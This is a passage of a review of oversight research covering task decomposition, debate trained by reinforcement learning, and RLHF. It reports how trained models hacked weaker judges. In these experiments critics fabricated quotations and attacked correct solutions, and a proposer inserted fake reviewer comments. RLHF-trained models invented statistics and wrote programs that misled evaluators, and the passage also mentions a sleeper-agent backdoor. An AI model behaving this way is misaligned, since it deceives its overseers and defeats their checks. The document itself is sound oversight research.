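| Which groups did the trial have? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

All of these scores come from papers the researchers held back for testing. Some of the tests were small, and the placebo descriptions covered only 20 trials (p = 0.025).

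The gains are weaker evidence for splitting up reasoning than the table suggests. The route that listed the trial's groups copied the researchers' own way of reasoning, but it contributed almost nothing. Whenever it identified a likely placebo group, it also indicated that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, so the result was inconclusive. Nearly all the gains came from asking about each paragraph. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was 94% accurate at the same task, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

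The question about adherence to treatment has a similar weakness. The papers reported this for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, better than the original system. Part of the improvement also came from putting worked examples in the prompt. On the language-processing papers, better paragraph selection raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and then adding examples raised it to 69%.

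Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Newer models that can reliably read a whole paper may benefit less from decomposition.

Extra steps could also make the results worse. In one such step, the system reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded those that seemed unnecessary. When the task was to list a paper's experiments, this step raised the share of selected paragraphs that were relevant from 14% to 29%, but lowered the share of relevant paragraphs that the system found from 77% to 54%. Adding the step to one version of the system reduced its accuracy at identifying trial groups from 72% to 56%.

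The researchers could easily locate such failures in the records of model calls, which is an advantage over a system that gives only an answer. But they always had the correct answers, so they knew which records to open. An overseer without the correct answers would have to inspect the steps behind every plausible answer, including the right ones.

This way of working also takes a lot of computation and labor. Some decompositions require hundreds of model calls, and developers have to find and fix the failures by hand, using answers that experts have prepared. Reppert and his co-authors list distillation as future work that could bring the computation needed closer to that of answering directly. They expected that without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush" methods that supervise each step. Those methods would then fail to be performance-competitive, even if their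 steps were honest.

### Whether the steps produce the answer

Inspecting a model's steps is useful only if its answer depends on them. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may have reached the answer some other way. Reppert and colleagues point out that using a separate model call to produce the answer can rule this out. If that call receives the written reasoning and nothing else that would let it solve the task, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

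Radhakrishnan, who wrote Anthropic's 2023 debate update, studied this with Nguyen and other colleagues in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They compared three ways of answering a question:

- In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps and then its answer in a single text.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in a single text.
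- In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, and a final call combines the results.

The researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. They also put misleading hints in the prompt to see how much they changed the answer.

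Factored decomposition was much more faithful than chain-of-thought reasoning, but kept only some of its accuracy gains. This loss of accuracy resembles the legibility tax. Using separate contexts also requires more model calls.

Faithful reasoning can still be false, because if the model answers a subquestion wrongly, a faithful final answer will depend on that mistake. The method makes it harder for the model to ignore its stated steps, but someone still has to check whether those steps are true.

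Models can also make mistakes when they combine the parts. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues of questions for which a model could answer every subquestion correctly. The models still got about 40% of the full questions wrong. Having the model write out and answer follow-up questions narrowed this gap, which is evidence for splitting questions into parts. The gap also means that combining facts is a separate skill, and that an overseer who checks only the parts may miss a mistake in the conclusion.

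Small error rates also compound. If a task has nine parts and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will get all nine right only 63% of the time. The overseer needs some way to notice when a part is wrong.

### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured whether splitting a solution into parts helps people notice and fix mistakes. They took a model's possibly wrong solution to a programming problem and had a model divide it into simpler pieces, each handling one subtask.

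Some ways of splitting a solution are more useful to a reader than others. Wen and his co-authors defined the "assistive value" of a split as how feasible it is for people to repair the divided solution and how quickly they can do it. They recorded people repairing solutions that were split in different ways, then used these records as examples in the model's prompt. With the examples, the model could criticize, improve and rank possible splits.

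In 177 hours of human testing, non-experts with this help solved 33.3% more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast. They did about as well as experts without help.

This is the most direct evidence that splitting tasks can help people supervise work they would otherwise struggle to check. The measure of success is also harder to game than a rating, because a split that only looks clear does not help anyone repair the program. However, programming suits the method because running a repaired program on test cases shows whether the pieces work together, and so is likely to reveal errors in recombining them. There is no such test for other tasks, such as planning a city's transit system. The model also had no incentive to hide its mistakes in an innocent-looking piece.

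People have to do some of the work, producing the repair records and then repairing each solution. Amplification would also train a model on the repaired solutions, so that later solutions needed less repair.

### A question lost in the splitting

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that splitting a task can remove the question an overseer needs to answer. They take this from an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tried having a model split tasks, people help with the parts and a model recombine them.

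OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. If the score was below 0.8, a person had to answer that subtask. People could also see the other subtasks and change those answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer. On average, it made about nine subtasks per question and passed 20% of them to people.

Xu and colleagues used this method only on the questions where GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The table gives the number of test questions answered correctly, calculated from the percentages in the paper. The human answers are majority votes among non-specialist raters.

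| Questions | Total | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories and articles (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
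| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation helped most clearly with looking up facts, where it did better than either the model alone or people alone, though it beat people by only two questions. People answered nearly half of the subtasks there, so they had a real chance to contribute.

On the reading tasks, delegation gave four more correct answers than people working alone, but GPT-5-mini passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people. The score is therefore essentially the model's own, and is the same as the model achieved without help.

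The drop on science questions is also hard to interpret because the correct option always came first in the list, which may have helped people who guessed when they worked alone.

For the deception questions, raters read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one set, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the task into subtasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening if the user had asked for gardening advice. None of the subtasks was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers to all of them could not establish whether it was.

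The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero, but the detailed results are worse, with all 17 answers wrong. Someone answering 17 yes-or-no questions by coin flip would get them all wrong less than once in 100,000 tries. The recombined answers may therefore often have given no usable verdict, rather than a wrong one.

Seventeen questions and one model are not enough to estimate how often splitting a task fails in this way. The explanation is more informative than the score because it identifies an error that checking the parts would not reveal. For example, a person could confirm every statement about gardening without noticing the suspicious link.

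Confidence scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. On the full deception sets, GPT-5-mini's confidence in its overall verdicts was no better than chance at predicting whether they were correct.

This experiment does not test amplification as proposed, because in the proposal a human expert chooses the subquestions. But in the 2018 design, a model that imitates the expert breaks down most of the questions. If that model learns to split up the topic but leaves out the expert's actual concern, the same failure could recur. GPT-5-mini made this mistake by accident, but a dishonest model could make it deliberately by asking only harmless questions. In debate, an opponent would at least have an incentive to raise the omitted question.

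### Keeping the question in view

Shi and colleagues tried to fix the method. In their version, the model states the overall objective first and explains why each subtask matters to it. The model can also split unresolved subtasks again, and the person reviews the final answer. They tested this version with Gemini and committees of three raters on 3,957 questions, most related to AI safety.

The committees were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with the revised method. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini answered correctly by itself, and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong. Agreeing with Gemini more often made the committees more accurate overall, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason for having a human overseer.

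The same thing happened with plans that contained unsafe actions. Committees recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help and 84.9% with delegated subtasks.

One likely reason is that raters had little left to answer. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks beforehand and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work. The available records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results.

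The earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that it matters what an overseer is shown about each part of a task. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on human demonstrations of fact-checking. The model divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and reasons to a verdict on each claim. On 280 sentences where the model's confidence in its verdict was low, individual raters were 67.3% accurate without help and 73.3% accurate when they saw only the search results and selected quotations (p = 0.023).

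When raters saw the model's reasoning and verdicts as well as the quotations, they did not do significantly better than without help, and they did significantly worse on sentences the model had judged wrongly. Practiced raters no longer benefited even from the quotations alone. Amplification gives the overseer answers to subquestions, which are closer to verdicts than to quotations, so it may encourage the kind of reliance that hurt raters who saw the model's verdicts.

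## Reinforcement learning on debate before a weaker judge

A critic rewarded for finding faults might keep a judge from accepting wrong answers, but it might also learn to mislead the judge. In 2026 two teams used reinforcement learning to train models in this kind of setup, on mathematics problems with known answers. In both projects, models trained with a critic gave more accurate answers than models trained without one. But in one project the critic also learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. In the other, the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable with a critic than without one.

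### A proposer that picks its own answer

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to defend assigned answers, right or wrong, and measured success by judge accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, a proposer writes its own solution to a problem, a critic argues against it, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The rewards depend on the judge, whose weights stay fixed. The researchers don't use the true answers in training, only to evaluate the results.

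The proposer never has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, but the critic often has to attack a correct solution. The main measure of success is answer accuracy.

Both teams also trained models in two other ways for comparison. In the first, the same judge rewards the model, but there is no critic. This is a form of open consultancy, known more generally as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the second, a program sets the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the true one. The resulting model's performance is a rough upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve, and a useful critic should bring the proposer closer to it.

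### Critics that attack correct solutions

Wells and colleagues ran the smaller project, which Kenton and colleagues describe as similar to their own. Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of math competition problems. In the short version of the game, the critic replied once to the proposed solution, and in the long version, the proposer then answered and the critic replied again.

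The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended with higher accuracy than consultancy but lower accuracy than training on the true answers, as the team had predicted.

However, the judge got worse. In the long version, its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the long debates, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

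The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, because only relative rewards matter in this training. The reward for each solution is compared with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still earn more on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them, though from a noisier signal. If the judge rejected everything, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

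Wells and colleagues also tried Qwen3-30B as the judge. At the start, it could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. With this judge, the training methods gave similar answer accuracy. The critic again learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks, and the judge again began to reject correct solutions, though more slowly and less often.

The accuracy results are preliminary. They come from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the differences between the methods. The team had also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and had not tested which parts of the game were necessary. They present the results as early signs of promise and make no firm claims about which method is better. The finding about the critic is somewhat stronger because the same behaviour appeared with both judges and is easy to see in the transcripts.

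Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules more than the models. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, gets no reward for honesty, and speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They are unsure whether these changes would solve the problem or only lead to subtler versions of it.

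### How Google DeepMind set the rewards

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The Flash model started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

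A round of debate works as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample its verdict eight times.
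4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

Each player's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, so if six favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less erratic than using one, which would give either 0 or 1. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and either player gets −1 if its private reasoning is not in the required format.

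One network plays both roles, with different prompts. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random and generates the debate up to that point once. From this shared start, it samples several alternatives for the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the training.

The judge has to assess the final answer, not the reasoning. This makes its job harder than the theory of debate suggests, because a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right number. When the critic exposes such a flaw, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer is correct.

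### Detecting judge hacking

A proposer can hack the judge by getting wrong answers accepted, and a critic can do so by getting right answers rejected. Plain judge accuracy measures this poorly, because a judge that accepts everything can still have high accuracy when most answers are right.

Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient instead, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

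MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

- TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts.
- TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects.
- FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts.
- FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table shows the coefficient for an invented example with 75 right and 25 wrong answers.

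| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 74 | 22 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Hacked by the critic | 20 | 1 | 0.21 | 44% | 0.24 |

In the second row, the judge accepts nearly every answer. Its accuracy is still fairly high, but the coefficient falls by more than half. The coefficient falls just as far in the third row, where the judge rejects most of the correct answers.

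Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign of judge hacking, but it isn't conclusive. As a proposer gets better, its remaining mistakes may be more subtle, so an honest proposer could mislead the judge more often without trying to. The team therefore also looked at what the models had written.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

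| Training | Peak answer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reward, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the baseline divided by the gain from training on true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less precise than it looks because it is a ratio of two small differences. If debate's real peak were at the lower end of its interval, the percentage would be about 23%. The 77.3% also comes from a single training run, while the baseline figure combines three runs with different random seeds. The debate figure combines four runs, three with different word limits and one with a different prompt for the critic.

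Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when in fact they tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are harder than others. Debate probably does have a higher peak, since the different word limits produced similar results, but two points is a small improvement.

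Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. The researchers used the true answers to find the best moment in each run. A developer training a model on work that nobody can check would not know when accuracy had started to fall, and the rising reward would make training look successful. The developer would then end up with a model less accurate than the 72.6% in the table. Stopping late did much less harm with debate.

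### The price of training two players

Debate took more training steps than the baseline to reach its peak. Its learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, had to be a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable with two players. About half of each batch also went to training the critic instead of improving the solutions.

Because one network plays both roles, learning one can interfere with learning the other. Separate networks would avoid this but use twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues add that debate makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder to get right.

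The lower learning rate also makes the main result harder to interpret. A proposer that learns more slowly would presumably take longer to learn how to fool the judge, even if the critic contributed nothing. A baseline with the same low rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of the learning rate.

There is some evidence that slow learning is not the whole explanation. A steady win rate can mean either that both players have stopped learning or that they are improving equally fast, so the team tested saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved during roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer during the first 40%, but neither improved consistently after that. Accuracy levelled off at about the same point. If the proposer had only been learning slowly, it should have kept changing and probably started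 exploiting the judge eventually. The higher peak is also hard to explain by slow learning alone.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

The baseline model learned to insert review comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic, although this game had no critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did at 60%. The model also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

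In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile over the course of a day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The model counted only the cases where letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. In those cases, the order depends only on which of the first seven letters are still in the pile, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct total is 704.

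After reaching 128, the model added a series of imaginary reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompt). It also wrote several times about being rewarded. The judge repeated the model's argument, called it sound and accepted the answer.

The judge's evaluations also changed, although its weights did not. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the training and became more superficial, because the proposer had found a style of solution that discouraged checking. A developer who read a few transcripts would notice the fake reviews and could penalize them, but the proposer might then find a trick that is harder to spot.

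Skill at persuading the judge also seems to generalize better than skill at mathematics. When the researchers trained on only 20% of the problems, the model rewarded for true answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but the model rewarded by the judge had a smaller gap in reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a model could learn to hack its judge from a few tasks where hacking is possible, and then do it everywhere.

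### What the critic learned

Proposers trained against a critic did not develop the fake reviews, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic mainly learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles sometimes swayed a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

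Some critiques worked as debate is meant to work. One problem gave two sums that add up to 8 and asked for the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer found that the first sum could not be below about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no real numbers satisfy the conditions there, so the product could not reach this minimum. The judge checked this and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution about geometric sequences, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

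The critic's instructions made little difference by the end of training. One prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Critics often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but they rarely did later, and both prompts led to the same quibbling. Rewards also overrode the prompts in a separate test with players told to mislead the judge.

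In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain why they tolerate a critic that lies. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. Nobody will use the critic after training, so the method can still be working correctly as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. But their critics wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge had to rule against a "catastrophic" flaw, which looks more like judge hacking than an attorney's advocacy.

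### A judge that cannot solve the problems

The researchers expected debate to matter more for a judge that could not work out the answers itself, so they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. They also added a version of the game in which the proposer replies to the critique.

With this weakened judge, verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could reply to the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. Answer accuracy followed the same order. The three-turn game with the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of the two-turn game with the normal judge. An early test with the normal judge had found no benefit from the third turn.

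This is a rare case where a further exchange between the debaters helped. Earlier studies found that judges did about as well after one round, or after only the critic's first message, as after a longer exchange. The results may differ because those studies either held the debaters fixed while varying the number of turns, or trained them on texts hidden from the judge, who could not check a rebuttal.

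In the transcripts, the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. When allowed to reply, the proposer used bold type and capitals, as the critic had, and accused the critic of misrepresentation. In one debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to look closely at a correct piece of calculus, the proposer called the critique baseless, and the judge accepted the solution.

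The extra turn may therefore have helped mainly because the critic no longer spoke last. The judge also seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details in the three-turn game, which would be a better reason for the improvement. Kenton and colleagues see the result as tentative support for longer debates, though they had hoped for better behaviour from both players in the later turns.

### Critics rewarded for the truth

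One remedy could be to reward the critic for helping the judge reach the right verdict. This requires known answers, but it can help show whether the critic's problem is ability or incentives. Kenton and colleagues collected solutions from a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained only the critic, in two ways.

First, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. Then they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

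The critic could learn to recognize mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge of them. Elasky and colleagues had concluded from debates between untrained models that the critic must be better than the judge at classifying solutions. The DeepMind result suggests that this advantage is of limited use if the critic can't convey what it knows. The judge may have stuck too closely to its first impression, or its verdicts may have varied too much for the critic to learn what worked; the researchers did not establish which. The 150-word limit may also have contributed, since explaining a subtle error can easily take more words.

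This may also explain why debate fell about two and a half points short of training on true answers. The critic may have been able to find some of the proposer's mistakes but not explain them to this judge.

### Alternatives to a trained critic

The DeepMind team tried several other ways to protect the judge. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked the baseline judge, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In another, the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy then peaked lower and fell faster afterward, perhaps because the model had to devote effort to the format.

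In early experiments, a fixed critic, which received no training, did no better than no critic. The researchers take this as evidence that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. They also cite conflicting evidence from a best-of-N study by Gould and colleagues, in which adding a critic raised accuracy but optimizing the critic contributed little. Whether the critic needs training matters because a fixed critic would take less compute and could not learn to hack the judge.

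### Why the two projects disagree

The projects differ in several ways that could explain what happened to their judges.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
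| Limit on a critique | 768 tokens (several hundred words) | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the three-turn game |
| Effect of debate training on the judge | It rejected more correct solutions | It stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which made it artificially weak. Judging the solutions was also too easy to leave much room for improvement.

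Easy problems could encourage false critiques. If a proposer is right on 95 of 100 problems, an honest critic can win at most five debates, and it can win more only by getting the judge to reject correct solutions. If the proposer is right on 70, the critic can win up to 30 debates by finding real mistakes, so it is rewarded for learning to find them. A judge that starts out nearly perfect, like the Qwen judge, also has little room to improve with a critic's help and much more room to get worse.

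But this can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind team saw the same behaviour on its harder problems when it set no limit on the critiques. The critic exploited the judge's bias towards long critiques by writing longer and longer ones, and soon won on almost every problem. According to the team's post, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This fits the account of relative rewards above, since a proposer learns almost nothing from a judge that rejects nearly everything.

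Word limits therefore explain much of the difference, but they are not enough by themselves. With the weakened judge, the critic fabricated quotations within its limit, often without being penalized. Even with the normal judge, the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the game, though answer accuracy stayed stable. Llama 3.1 8B is small and may have been vulnerable for the same reason as the weakened Gemini judge. Nobody has yet tested the limits on the Qwen and Llama models or run the DeepMind game on MATH, which would help distinguish these causes.

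The two teams largely agree on the underlying problem. The DeepMind critic also gains from every rejection, and it speaks last in the two-turn game. It can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless the developer restricts the players. Carro and colleagues, who review both projects, likewise call judge exploitation an open challenge.

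In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a learning problem in which a model gradually improves from a judge's verdicts. Earlier theory had mostly analysed a single game. They prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns. They also find cases in which adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

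The word limit is a crude solution, because it restricts honest critiques as much as dishonest ones. A critic can explain a skipped case in a short proof in 100 words, but may not have room to explain a hidden assumption in a long research argument in the detail the judge needs. Kenton and colleagues hope to replace the limits with better rules or stronger judges.

Choosing a limit is also harder without known answers. A developer could easily tell from the rewards alone that a critic is winning nearly every debate. But a critic that wins somewhat too often is harder to recognize, because the developer can't tell whether it is misleading the judge or the proposer is making that many mistakes.

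## Whether persuading the judge goes with telling the truth

The experiments give conflicting results on whether judges become more accurate as models get better at persuading them. The table compares studies in which researchers selected or trained models to persuade a judge. A dash means a measure does not apply or has no comparable figure, usually because the researchers told the model which answer to defend.

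| Study | Model and method | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters, best-of-N | Rose | Rose | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultants, best-of-N | Rose | Fell | – |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Debaters, best of four | Seemed to rise | No significant change | – |
| Radhakrishnan | Debaters, reinforcement learning | Rose | No clear link to skill | – |
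| Arnesen and colleagues | Debaters, preference training | Rose | Rose by 4 points | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Consultants, preference training | Rose | No trend | – |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Prover, rewarded for right and convincing solutions | – | People about as accurate as before training | Rose from about 40% to 60% |
| Wells and colleagues | Proposer and critic, reinforcement learning | Critic won more often | Fell | Rose |
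| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Proposer alone, reinforcement learning | Rose | Verdicts became less reliable | Rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Proposer and critic, reinforcement learning | Both improved early, then levelled off | Verdicts stayed reliable for much longer | Rose, then levelled off |

Persuasiveness and judge accuracy clearly rose together only in debates about hidden stories. A link is easy to explain there, because a debater that finds better quotations in the story becomes more persuasive and also gives the judge more information. But Anthropic also used hidden stories and did not find a link. When models chose their own answers, verdict quality and answer quality could move in opposite directions, as Wells and colleagues found.

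### A well-informed judge is not evidence of honest debaters

Suppose a judge's accuracy in debates with assigned sides rises from 70% to 80% after the debaters have trained. One debater in each debate still argues for the wrong answer, as before training. The judge now rejects that answer more often, but the debaters have not become more honest.

This kind of training gives a model practice at defending falsehoods. In half of the pairs of speeches that Arnesen and colleagues used for training, both speeches defended the wrong answer, so the model learned which argument for a wrong answer the judge found more convincing.

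Higher judge accuracy still means that defending the right answer wins more often, which strengthens the incentive to defend it. Experiments that assign debaters their sides do not test the prediction that a model would learn to be truthful from this incentive.

Letting the model choose its answer is a better test, which can be scored by answer accuracy. But a model can support a correct answer with an invented quotation, and the critics in both reinforcement learning projects learned to make spurious objections. Most of these experiments measured only whether the answer was correct, not whether the argument was truthful or the model believed it.

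### Training on human approval

The judge that the proposer learned to fool in the 2026 experiments was a small model, and people might be harder to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with ordinary RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a separate project from Wen and Zhong's work on splitting up programs. The model chose its own answer and faced no opponent, much as in open consultancy.

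In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked one of two possible answers to a question from QuALITY and argued for it. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, which predict human ratings. One had learned from people's verdicts, collected by Khan and colleagues, on arguments about QuALITY stories. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

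The other task was to write programs for problems from a test set called APPS. A pilot study found that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The actual correctness of the programs correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

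After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics judged the models' outputs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, reward from QuALITY verdicts | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
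|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

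The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. The evaluators probably did not become less careful either. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for true correctness, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to be the cause.

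The trained models were better at making errors look plausible. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

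The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. On one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The later model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

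This is strong evidence that training on approval can make a model more misleading without anyone intending it. The size of the effect in other settings is less clear, because the models were small and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in three minutes. An opponent might have pointed out the invented statistics, but the researchers did not test debate.

### Why a detector for deliberate deception failed

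If people cannot see that an answer is misleading, they might still be able to detect it from the model's internal workings. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe to detect a "sleeper agent", a model that many of them had helped train to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

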